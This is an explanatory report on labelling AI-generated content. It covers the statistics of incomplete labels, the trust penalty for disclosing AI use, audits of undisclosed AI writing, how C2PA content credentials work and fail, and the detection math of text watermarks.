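If 100 of 1,000 images are AI-generated and 30 of those are labelled, readers' confidence that an unlabelled image is genuine should rise from 90% to 92.8%. Someone who treats every unlabelled image as genuine will still be wrong about 70 of them. If 90 are labelled, confidence should rise to 98.9%, and the same person will be wrong about 10.

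The German experiment gives a rough idea of whether people adjust enough. Six of the twelve images were synthetic, and three of those six were labelled. Of the nine unlabelled images, three were synthetic, or 33%. A reader who knew these numbers and had no other clues should have become 17 percentage points more confident that an unlabelled image was genuine, but people's ratings rose by about 2 points.

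So people seem to have adjusted too little, which is the opposite of what critics of labels fear. But the comparison is loose, because participants didn't know how many images were synthetic or how many of those had labels. They could also look for clues in the pictures, which would make the labels on other images less relevant. And even if the average adjustment was too small, a few people may have taken every unlabelled image to be genuine.

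The same experiment can help estimate whether incomplete labelling does more good than harm. Suppose a platform has 100 synthetic images, a label lowers belief in an image by 0.091, and the presence of labels raises belief in each unlabelled synthetic image by 0.019. If the platform labels 30 of the images, belief falls by a total of 2.7 for those 30 and rises by 1.3 for the other 70, so the labels do more good than harm. If it labels only 10, belief falls by 0.9 and rises by 1.7, so they do more harm than good. The two effects balance at about 17 labels.

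The true break-even point is probably lower, because people who rarely see labels have less reason to draw conclusions when one is missing. By this estimate, the 33% coverage that Rijsbosch and colleagues measured for harmful deepfakes would be enough to break even.

Misleading captions on real photographs make the balance less favourable. Suppose 50 of the 900 genuine images have misleading captions. Before the platform labels any images, these make up 5% of the unlabelled images. If it labels every synthetic image, their share rises to 5.6%, because the same 50 are now among only 900 unlabelled images. Readers should therefore be slightly more alert to such captions, but the people in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues became less alert to them.

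If the platform correctly labels 30 synthetic images but also labels 1% of the 900 genuine ones as synthetic, 9 of its 39 labels are wrong. In discussion groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues held with 18 people, some could accept an occasional error, but one said, "if it even happens once then no trust". A reader who follows that rule will soon ignore every label, including the 30 correct ones.

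Readers can't calculate this themselves, because they don't know how many synthetic images a platform misses or how many genuine ones it mislabels. An unlabeled image could have a 7.2% chance of being synthetic on one platform and a 1.1% chance on another, though the two feeds look the same. Platforms could regularly have outsiders check a random sample of posts and publish both error rates. Few users would read the figures, but journalists and regulators could use them to tell the public how far to trust a missing label.

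## Why people do not disclose

Many labels are missing because the people who used AI have a reason not to say so. Software can mark a picture automatically, but journals, stores and platforms rely on people to report their own AI use for most text and for any picture that has lost its mark. People usually lose nothing by staying silent, but if they report their AI use, they risk a disclosure penalty, which is a loss of trust or value for admitting it.

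### What honesty costs

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, measured how much trust people lose by disclosing AI use in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports some of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

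Disclosure reduced trust even when people worded it more gently, saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. So a job applicant whose word processor corrected the spelling could lose trust by mentioning it, even though the information would be almost useless to the employer.

Schilke and Reimann argue that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work seems less legitimate when its author admits to handing some of it over. A legal duty to disclose doesn't solve this. *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*, from the journal that published their research, reports that the penalty for disclosing appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

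Trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use. This gives people a reason to disclose, but only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose *D* is the harm a person suffers from disclosing, *E* is the harm from being exposed, and *q* is the chance of exposure. The average harm from staying silent is then *qE*, which is less than *D* whenever *q* is less than *D*/*E*. If exposure is twice as harmful as disclosure, a purely selfish person will stay silent unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. If it is five times as harmful, the threshold is 20%.

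The penalty also affects how people judge the work itself. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 people, according to the abstract in Lewis's *Selling Advice* (2026). Disclosing AI use lowered ratings of the writing by an average of 6.2%, according to the business school Michigan Ross.

### How much AI use goes unreported

Three large audits have compared estimated AI use with what people disclosed. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers newspapers. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic* (He and Bu, 2025) covers journals in the top quarter of their fields, and *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) covers candidates for US political office.

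| Audit | Sample | Detector and its errors | Estimated AI share | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 186,507 articles from 1,528 US newspapers, June to September 2025 | Pangram, a commercial detector; wrongly flags 0.001% to 0.10% of human-written articles | 9.1% of articles, wholly or partly | 7 of 200 flagged articles |
| He and Bu | 5.2 million papers from 5,114 journals, 2021 to June 2025 | Word frequencies; no error rate for single papers | Roughly 17% in early 2025 | 76 of 75,172 full papers published since 2023 |
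| Gueorguieva and colleagues | Websites, emails and X posts from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates, 2023 to 2025 | Pangram for text; a general-purpose AI model for images, with many errors | 7.6% of texts, 6.1% of images | One website; none of 505 posts with flagged images |

The newspaper figures are the most reliable. Pangram's maker reports the lowest error rate in the table, and an outside study found 0.08%. The highest comes from Russell and colleagues' own check, in which Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before ChatGPT existed. Even at that rate, only about 190 of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be false alarms. Some of these researchers work for Pangram's maker, but a rival detector agreed with Pangram on 88% of a test set of 1,000 articles.

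A flag is harder to interpret, because Pangram classed 43% of the flagged articles as a mixture of human and AI writing and can't show whether AI drafted a passage or only tidied it. Few readers may want a notice about tidying. But a notice would have been informative on articles that AI wrote in full. The researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found fabricated or incorrect claims in 41, compared with 5 of 100 articles that Pangram classed as human-written. Of the 200 newspapers in the disclosure check, 186 had no public policy on AI, so most of the reporters had no published rule to follow.

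About 70% of the journals had an AI policy by January 2025, and nearly all of these policies required disclosure. Yet AI text increased just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. Two thirds of the 76 disclosures came from journals with a policy, about the share we would expect if policies had no effect on disclosure and journals in both groups published the same number of papers on average.

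He and Bu estimate that in early 2025, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. This ratio is rough. They looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgments sections, so they missed any elsewhere. They also detected AI use from word frequencies, which can't distinguish light polishing from drafting and can flag formulaic technical prose as AI text.

Later counts are higher, at least where publishers ask directly. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found disclosures in 1.1% of engineering articles from 2024 and 3.7% of those from 2025. Most were in articles from Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration.

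The evidence on campaign images is much weaker than it looks. When Gueorguieva and colleagues tested their detector on 170 AI images and 170 others, it wrongly flagged about one in ten of the others (5.2% of the whole test set). At that rate, false alarms alone could account for all the campaign images it flagged. The result for text is firmer. But most state laws cover only "materially deceptive" AI content, so many of these campaigns probably had no legal duty to disclose.

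### What happens when everyone has to answer

Whether people disclose AI use depends heavily on how they are asked, as submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, show. For 2026, ICLR encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI use, and *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found that 64% of 19,525 submissions disclosed some. For 2027, ICLR made the section compulsory. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) examined the statements in 160 of the new submissions and found that none reported using no AI.

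People who must say whether they used AI can hide it only by lying or giving a vague answer. A compulsory question probably also makes admitting AI use less embarrassing, since others are admitting it too.

It doesn't guarantee a truthful answer, though. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an identical three-paragraph statement in 95 of the 2026 submissions. It said that AI had only polished the writing and had played no part in the ideas or experiments. A detector flagged the statement as AI-generated.

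### Why silence doesn't give people away

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will end up revealing it, even if no law requires them to. Economists call this process unraveling.

Suppose five writers wrote 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of their own work, and readers value work by how much of it the writer wrote. If all five stay silent, readers assume each wrote the average, 50%. The writers at 100% and 75% therefore gain by proving how much they wrote. The remaining three average 25%, so the writer at 50% now gains by disclosing too. The last two average 12.5%, so the writer at 25% also discloses. Only the writer at 0% is still silent, and readers can infer from the silence that this writer wrote nothing.

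In *Revealing good deeds*, Harrs, Rockenbach and Wenner (2022) set up laboratory markets in which producers could reveal how socially responsible their products were. When disclosure was voluntary and free, the markets came close to full transparency.

With AI use, the process breaks down because writers can't easily prove what they did. A writer who did none of the work can claim to have done all of it, and readers have no good way to check. Text watermarks may eventually help, but current detectors are a poor substitute. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) tested a detector on articles in *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal. The detector flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors had disclosed AI use, perhaps because some had used very little. In the months before chatbots became popular, it flagged up to 2.2% of papers, presumably nearly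 all by mistake. At that rate, a journal that relied on it could wrongly accuse as many as 22 of every 1,000 honest authors.

Unraveling also requires readers to assume the worst when a writer discloses nothing, and at present they would usually be wrong. If Pangram's flags are correct, a newspaper article with no disclosure has about a 9% chance of containing AI text, almost the same as any other article. Most readers presumably take such an article to be human-written already, so a reporter who wrote every word gains little by saying so. Unraveling may therefore never start, because it begins with writers who used no AI disclosing that fact.

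Most AI disclosure rules also call for people with bad news to speak first, whereas in the economists' account, people with good news speak first and everyone else follows. The "Human Authored" mark for books is closer to that account because it lets writers announce good news, though it too relies on their word.

Finally, an author's silence is hard to interpret when it's unclear what the rule covers. Mohapatra and Pruthi examined the policies of four major computer science societies and found that none specified what details a disclosure should contain. Two asked authors to disclose any use of AI but gave little guidance on when or where to report it. An author who says nothing may be hiding that a chatbot wrote the draft, or may have assumed that grammar correction didn't count.

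People also tend to decide what needs disclosing in ways that favour themselves. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) interviewed a creator who used AI to extend pictures to fit a magazine layout. The creator considered these edits too minor to disclose, and also worried that viewers who saw an AI label would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. More generally, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) found in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* that readers consider disclosure more necessary than writers do.

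Some rules also discourage disclosure. Many journals forbid peer reviewers to use AI, so a reviewer who discloses using it admits to breaking the rules, as *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) points out. The paper proposes letting reviewers declare different levels of use instead.

### Whether the stigma fades as AI spreads

If people penalise AI use because it seems improper, the penalty should shrink once most of them use AI themselves. The best evidence for this comes from software engineers. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where 41% of the engineers had adopted AI. Engineers who hadn't adopted it rated authors who disclosed AI use 0.46 standard deviations less competent. Among those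 who had, the difference was 0.02.

If those two figures stayed the same while adoption rose to 90%, the average penalty would fall from about 0.3 standard deviations to about 0.06. But late adopters may not come to think like early ones. Some may use AI only because their employer expects it, and still think less of colleagues who use it.

In late 2025, Butler and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers, almost 98% of whom already used AI to write code, each review four pieces of code with notes on whether the author had used AI and whether the author was junior or senior. Noting AI use lowered their ratings of the author's competence by a statistically insignificant 0.07 standard deviations, and the results ruled out a penalty as large as the one in China. The engineers did rate junior authors as less competent for identical code, so they weren't just ignoring the notes.

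The engineers may still have missed some of the AI notes, because the researchers didn't check whether each engineer had noticed them. Microsoft also sells AI coding tools, and its staff may be unusually comfortable with them. Schilke and Reimann, by contrast, found a penalty even among people who used AI often. Both results could be right if the penalty depends less on whether people use AI than on whether they think its use is accepted in that kind of work.

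Disclosure can even help in a community that is used to AI. Leysen and colleagues describe an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which machine-learning experts rated three versions of a paper's abstract: one by people, one by AI, and one by people with AI editing. Experts who were told how each version was written rated all three higher than experts who had to guess, perhaps because guessing was distracting.

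None of this shows that the penalty fell between 2023 and 2026, because the studies use different tasks and wording, and compare different groups of people rather than the same kind of people in different years. Schilke and Reimann say in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that it is unclear whether the penalty will fade.

### Whether ubiquity makes silence normal

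People may also stop disclosing AI use because it no longer seems worth mentioning. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers in which one apparent reason for not disclosing AI use was that it had become normal. This can happen even without stigma, as with spelling checkers, which few authors mention.

Commercial incentives could also discourage disclosure. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models a platform that earns commission on what its creators publish and penalises those it catches hiding AI use. While AI content is worth little, the platform sets a high penalty and creators who use AI disclose it. As AI content becomes more valuable, the platform lowers the penalty to avoid driving that content away, and some creators start to hide their AI use. This result is theoretical, but platforms that profit from AI content do have less reason to punish creators who conceal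 it.

The stigma may also shift from using AI at all to using it heavily. Leysen and colleagues took 150 ICLR submissions, changed only the statement about AI use, and had six AI systems review the different versions. None of the six significantly lowered its rating for disclosed help with writing, code or research. All six gave lower average ratings to papers described as done entirely by AI, and three did so for papers whose experiments were described as planned and run by an AI agent under the authors' review. Human reviewers may react differently, and the study used only one wording for each level of assistance.

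If they react similarly, authors will freely admit to light use and play down heavy use. That would undermine the most useful part of the ICLR statements, the reported level of use, which still distinguishes papers when everyone says they used AI. Leysen and colleagues sorted 159 of the statements by the most AI had done: 61 reported help with writing, 37 with code and 37 with research, while 24 described AI doing research work largely on its own. Knowing a paper's group provides about 1.9 bits of information, close to the maximum of 2 for four groups. But many of the authors wrote only that AI had "assisted", which could mean anything from correcting commas to running most of the experiments.

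## Signed records of origin: how C2PA works and how far it has spread

A camera or editing program can record AI use automatically, even if its owner would not have mentioned it. The main standard for such records, Content Credentials, attaches cryptographically signed metadata to a file to show where the file came from and how it changed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the standard. Six organisations, including Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft, founded the coalition in 2021, and Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Sony and TikTok have since joined its steering committee.

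### How a record follows a picture

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flood, and a newspaper edits and publishes it. If all their equipment supports Content Credentials, the process has five steps:

1. The camera writes a manifest, which is a set of claims about the picture, such as which model of camera took it and when.
2. The camera calculates a hash of the picture and adds it to the manifest. A hash is a short code computed from a file's data, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. The hash therefore ties the claims to this particular picture.
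3. The camera signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature using a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. At the newspaper, an editor crops the picture and uses AI to clean up a corner. The editing program writes a second manifest, which lists these changes, contains a new hash and refers back to the first manifest. The program signs it with its own key.
5. A reader opens the published picture in a checking tool, known as a validator. The validator recalculates the hash, checks the signatures and looks for the signers on the coalition's trust list.

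These signatures identify products rather than people. A publisher that wants its name in the record needs a second certificate, which costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a year, according to IPTC (2026). IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, keeps a list of verified news publishers but doesn't judge the quality or truth of their reporting.

Few tools can yet hide sensitive details, such as where a source was standing, so for now IPTC advises publishers to discard the history from the earlier steps and attach a new manifest with only the claims they are willing to vouch for. A reader who checks the flood picture may therefore see the newspaper's name but not the AI edit.

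Records also get lost by accident, because much ordinary software drops metadata when it resizes or converts a file. As a backup, a toolmaker can store a copy of the manifest in an online database and mark the picture with an invisible watermark that points to the copy. Google does this for pictures from its Gemini models, and OpenAI has said it will add the same kind of watermark. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes this combination as the most promising route to reliable results. But software detects watermarks statistically, so it will sometimes miss one or find one that isn't there.

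The standard now covers sound, video and many kinds of documents, but it works poorly for text. Young and colleagues note that signed metadata needs a format with room for it, such as a PDF or an Office document. When someone copies a paragraph from a chatbot into an email, its signed record is not copied with it.

### What a valid record proves

| Result of the check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
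|---|---|---|
| Valid record from a trusted signer | The signer made these claims about this file, and the protected data hasn't changed since | Whether the claims are true and complete, and whether the scene was genuine |
| Valid signature, but the hash doesn't match | The file changed after signing | Whether someone tampered with it or a web server merely compressed it |
| Expired certificate or unknown signer | The file has a record, but the validator can't vouch for it | Whether the claims are reliable |
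| No record | Nothing about the file's origin | Whether a camera, a person or an AI model made it |

A signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out. It also can't show that a scene is real. A camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged event, and a newspaper can sign a real photograph of a flood whose caption names the wrong country.

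Some camera makers are trying to close part of this gap. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026) advertises a check that the camera photographed a real, three-dimensional subject and not a flat picture on a screen. Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* reports that individual photographers can now buy the service, which covers still images but not video. It would help detect a photographed screen, but not actors or a false caption.

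Katz (2026) argues in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label* that provenance records might have reduced the harm from the cloned voice in Slovakia. Katz works for Encypher, which sells signing tools. A record would have helped if the forger had used a voice generator that signs its output and the platforms had shown the record to listeners. A missing record would have proved little, because a genuine secret recording of a politician probably wouldn't have had one either.

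### How many news pictures have a record

The best public count comes from IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026). Each month its software visits major news sites around the world and downloads the main picture from up to 20 recent articles on each. On 1 July 2026 it found manifests in 15 of 6,845 pictures, or 0.22%. On 1 November it checked 7,350 pictures from 477 publishers in 122 countries and found manifests in about 40, or 0.54%.

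The share more than doubled in four months, but this may not be a general trend. One publisher can supply 20 pictures, so two newsrooms that began signing everything could account for the whole increase.

IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) describes the 15 pictures from July, and few look like signed photojournalism. Four came from IPTC's own website. OpenAI had signed six, so those were probably AI-made illustrations, and the design software companies Adobe and Canva had signed five. No camera maker had signed any of them, although an Adobe record can include an earlier one from a camera. Two pictures failed the check, one because the file had changed after signing and the other because its certificate had expired.

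Metawatch measures what reaches readers of news sites. It can't distinguish a picture that lost its record from one that never had one, and some sites may send its software different files from those that people see. But news sites were discarding metadata before C2PA existed. A 2018 study by an organisation other than IPTC found that 80% of pictures had no embedded metadata of any kind, not even the photographer's name. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) puts that share at 89.3% in September 2026.

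### Phones, cameras and the coalition's own figures

Far more files start out with a record. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft sign the pictures their AI tools make. Google's Pixel 10 signs photographs as it takes them, and Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds records to pictures edited with AI, according to IPTC. Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony sell cameras that can sign photographs, but these are mostly expensive professional models, and the Leica and Nikon models use older versions of the standard.

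Apple has taken a separate approach with its Reference Image feature for the iPhone 18 Pro, which relies on people trusting Apple's signature. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes this design as moving trust away from C2PA. Platforms that want to show the origin of every phone photo may therefore have to support at least two systems.

News organisations have begun to sign their work too. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast. IPTC reports that a Japanese broadcaster said at a meeting in Tokyo in October 2026 that it had used C2PA in production for a year. The British government started a trial on some of its own content that month, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials* (2026).

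In February 2026, C2PA announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates "have live applications" of Content Credentials. The Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-founded group that promotes the standard, gives the same figure for its own membership, while IPTC puts C2PA's membership at a little over 400. If most of the 6,000 are Initiative members, the figure is a poor guide to how many organisations and people sign files, because it mainly counts those who have joined a group that promotes the standard.

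A stricter measure is the coalition's conformance programme, which opened in 2025 and determines which products may join the official trust list. The coalition froze its older, interim list at the start of 2026, as IPTC (2025) had said it would. In July 2026, IPTC knew of seven commercial products on the programme's register that newsrooms could build into their own systems. Only one had built-in support for IPTC's recommended way of adding a publisher's name.

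### What platforms do with the records

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in autumn 2025. The platforms labelled 169 (33%). Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. At about the same time, The Washington Post took a video made with OpenAI's Sora that had Content Credentials and uploaded it to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real.

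Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram had improved when Indicator repeated its audit with more than 200 new images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

Much of the remaining failure occurs because companies write and read different kinds of record. OpenAI and Google use different versions of C2PA manifests. Meta's AI tool writes a similar statement in an older kind of metadata, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. The table, based on IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), shows which toolmakers' records three platforms recognised.

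| Platform | OpenAI's pictures | Google's pictures | Meta's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pinterest | Yes | No | Yes |
| Instagram | Apparently not | Apparently not | Some |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised pictures from two of the three toolmakers, which would explain why both scored 67%. IPTC recommends that toolmakers write both kinds of record, which would take little work. Platforms could achieve the same result by reading both kinds.

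There is less evidence since then. In August 2026, after new laws had begun to require AI companies to offer public detection tools, Indicator looked for them at thirteen companies (*AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*). Seven appeared to have none. Only one of the tools it found correctly identified every test image from its own company's generator.

### Why one missing link is enough

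Even when a platform recognises a record, the viewer may not be able to check it. LinkedIn puts a small "cr" pin on pictures with valid Content Credentials, and anyone who clicks it can see who signed the picture. But the copy LinkedIn displays no longer contains the record, so viewers can't download the picture and check the record themselves. On most other websites, people see no sign of Content Credentials unless they install a browser extension.

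The flood picture has to pass through a camera, an editing program, the newspaper's publishing system, a delivery network and a social media platform. If each of the five keeps the record 90% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, the record reaches the viewer 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If each keeps it 80% of the time, it reaches the viewer 33% of the time. If the platform never displays records, the viewer won't see the record there even if the other four always keep it.

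This weakens each company's reason to take part. A newspaper pays for certificates and changes its software, but its readers see the result only if other companies do their share. Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* reports that participants at a June 2026 journalism event said the standard was hard to use in practice because it affects every step from the camera to the screen.

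The technical problem is solvable, though. IPTC says most delivery networks have a setting for keeping metadata. None of *USA Today*'s pictures had credit details in a 2019 study, but 95% of those Metawatch sampled in its latest comparison did. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to adopt C2PA tomorrow and lack only the will.

EU law puts little pressure on platforms to preserve marks, because they aren't deployers of content they merely carry. California's inspection rule for large platforms, which starts in January 2027, will be the first real test of whether a legal duty works better than the European Commission's encouragement.

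### Whether the records are secure

An independent security analysis, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, April 2026), concluded that the C2PA standard failed to meet its own security goals and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

When a company learns that a signing key has been stolen or misused, it revokes the certificate. One of the researchers' objections is that the standard doesn't require validators to check for revocation. Nikon revoked a camera's certificate in November 2025 after someone got the camera to sign an AI image. More than six months later, according to the researchers, one approved validator still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

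Honest records can also fail. A picture that Arizona's Secretary of State signed in a pilot project passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. American law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months. The standard also leaves parts of a file unprotected by the signature, including the location on some Pixel photos, so a validator may display details that the signature doesn't guarantee.

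In July, IPTC replied to such concerns in general terms, writing that recent versions had addressed problems in early ones and that the underlying cryptography also protects online banking. The researchers object to how the standard uses the cryptography, not to the cryptography itself. They found that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro had adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 had addressed none of their concerns. On this evidence, a valid record is a useful reason to believe a claim about an ordinary news picture, but a court should look for further evidence.

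Young and colleagues, whose employer helped found C2PA, share some of these doubts. They don't think an ordinary offline camera can provide high-confidence records unless it has secure hardware for signing. Certificates can now show how secure the signing device was, but platforms haven't yet worked out how to explain that to viewers.

### Overpromising and privacy

Promoters of the standard, including IPTC and Microsoft in its report, agree that it can't show whether content is true. But Golaszewski and colleagues found that advertising and public statements had sometimes promised more. *Digital Provenance*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, cites *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, a paper from the American research institute RAND, as a warning against overestimating what these systems can do for security.

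Viewers may mistake a record of origin for an endorsement. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, an experiment with about 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Norway, reports the effect in its title. The added trust helps careful publishers, but it could also help careless ones, who can buy the same certificate.

Privacy groups worry about what else a record may contain. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* says that the standard lets creators opt in and hide some details, but warns that companies could override these protections in their own products. C2PA's own study of possible harms acknowledges that its system could cause people to lose control over personal information and help governments or others suppress speech.

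*How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker installs C2PA software because her distributors require it, and gives her name and email address during installation. She later films corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass the footage to reporters anonymously. The C2PA record, meant to expose AI use, could reveal her identity even though she used no AI.

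IPTC answers that nobody has to enter identifying details, and a source can identify themselves privately to a news organisation, which then signs the footage in its own name. This works for people who know a newsroom they can trust. IPTC also quotes a consultant who argues that complete anonymity and verified authenticity are incompatible. That seems too strong, since the signature from Apple's feature authenticates a photo without naming the photographer. But InfoQ reports that developers on the forums Hacker News and Reddit objected that the anonymity depends on Apple's cloud service.

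### Distrust of unsigned work

IPTC hopes that a missing record will one day suggest that content may be untrustworthy. That inference would be absurd today, because it would cast doubt on more than 99% of news pictures.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures are fakes, and none of the fakes has a signed record. If 0.54% of the 900 genuine pictures have one, about 995 pictures are unsigned and 10% of these are fake, the same share as among all 1,000. If 90% of the genuine pictures have one, only 190 pictures are unsigned and 53% of these are fake. Viewers would then have good reason to suspect unsigned pictures, but they would still be wrong about 90 genuine ones. Many of these would probably come from people with old phones or good reasons to hide their identity.

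Young and colleagues recognise this danger and want companies to agree on displays that don't discredit authentic pictures that lack records. A neutral message such as "origin unknown" would be accurate, but it would appear on nearly everything for years, and most people would soon stop reading it.

### Who decides what viewers see

Even a full edit history doesn't remove the need for a threshold for AI disclosure. The software records everything, from sharpening to an invented person, so that viewers can decide for themselves what matters. But a history of forty edits doesn't fit under a picture on a phone, so somebody has to choose the few words that appear there.

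Toolmakers make part of this choice when they decide which operations to record as AI use. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) introduces a July 2026 paper on identifying synthetic and non-synthetic content, the coalition's attempt to make those decisions more consistent. Platforms make the rest of the choice when they decide how to show the record. TikTok turns a record of AI generation into a visible label, while LinkedIn shows a pin that people have to click for details. The same file can therefore look suspicious on one platform and unremarkable on another.

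A short summary can also be badly wrong, as when Meta labelled retouched photographs "Made with AI" in 2024. Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online* describes a real photograph that accurately shows the size of a crowd, but that a validator would class as AI-generated because of a subtle edit. Anyone who wanted to deny the crowd's size could then cite the validator's result.

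Young and colleagues suggest showing where in a picture the edits are, with small versions of the originals if possible. For the flood picture, an outline around the cleaned-up corner would show readers that AI hadn't added the water. This would be much better than a yes-or-no caption. But if the outline appears only after a click, experience with consent pop-ups suggests that few people will see it. If it appears automatically, a designer still has to decide whether sharpening should get one.

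The complete history is most useful to people with a reason to study it, such as a picture editor, an insurer or a landlord who doubts a photograph of a damp wall. For everyone else, the threshold for disclosure is whatever triggers the first visible label. A platform can change that trigger in a software update without consulting anyone, so a law that requires records but doesn't specify what viewers must see lets the platform decide when to tell them about AI use.

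## Text watermarks: what a trace of AI proves

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so unlike signed metadata, it survives copying and pasting. Several of the largest AI companies now add one to their models' writing, mainly because EU law requires them to mark AI-made text.

### How the pattern gets into the words

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time, and 200 tokens make about 150 English words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and software picks one of the more likely ones at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", where either "overcast" or "grey" would do and a random number normally decides between them.

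With a watermark, that number comes from a secret key combined with the previous few words. Readers can't tell the difference, but someone with the key can work out which words it favoured at each point and count how often the text contains them. Watermarked writing contains them more often than human writing, which matches the key only by chance.

There are two main ways to watermark text. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, by the French AI company Mistral, describes an early method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. At each step, the software uses the key to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green words somewhat more likely. This slightly changes how the model writes. Newer methods, including those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral, leave the model's probabilities alone and change only the source of the randomness. Anthropic compares this to playing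 Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The moves are just as random, but someone who knows pi could check afterwards how the players chose them.

The arithmetic is simplest for green lists. Suppose the key makes half the vocabulary green at each step, so that about half the tokens in any human text are green by chance. If a share *m* of a text's *n* tokens is green, its distance from chance, in standard deviations, is

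*z* = (2*m* − 1)√*n*

The table shows what this means for texts in which 60% of the tokens are green.

| Length in tokens | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens in the text | Chance that unmarked text has as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 30 | about 10% |
| 200 | 100 | 120 | about 0.3% |
| 800 | 400 | 480 | about 1 in 100 million |

The same 60% is very weak evidence in a short comment and close to conclusive in a 600-word article. Li Chen and Kim designed a different watermark and derived a similar result: its chance of a false alarm shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer.

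### Why some text carries little signal

The key can influence the wording only where the model has a choice. *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (2025) gives the example of asking a chatbot for Shakespeare's most famous saying. The best answer is "To be, or not to be", which leaves no choice for the key to influence. Researchers call the amount of choice entropy and measure it in bits, like the information in a label.

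If the model has no real choice for half of a text's tokens, those tokens match the key only by chance, and the green share falls from 60% to 55%. The text must then be four times as long to get the same score from the formula. Factual prose, mathematics and computer code leave the model less choice than essays, so they carry weaker marks.

Proofreading leaves even less of a watermark. Suppose a model corrects a 300-token email and changes 10 tokens, of which 6 are green instead of the expected 5. That adds one green token to a count that typically varies by eight or nine by chance. Anthropic warns that a few corrections may not be detected. A detector would probably find no watermark in the job applicant's spell-checked cover letter.

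The EU's code of practice exempts "very short text" from watermarking, which Freshfields, a law firm, takes to mean text under 200 tokens. Companies must watermark anything longer, although the European Commission accepts in the code that the watermark may be less reliable than in very long text. OpenAI's tests suggest that 200 tokens is a sensible threshold. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the company's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, when set to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked passages. Detection rates for mathematics were "substantially lower".

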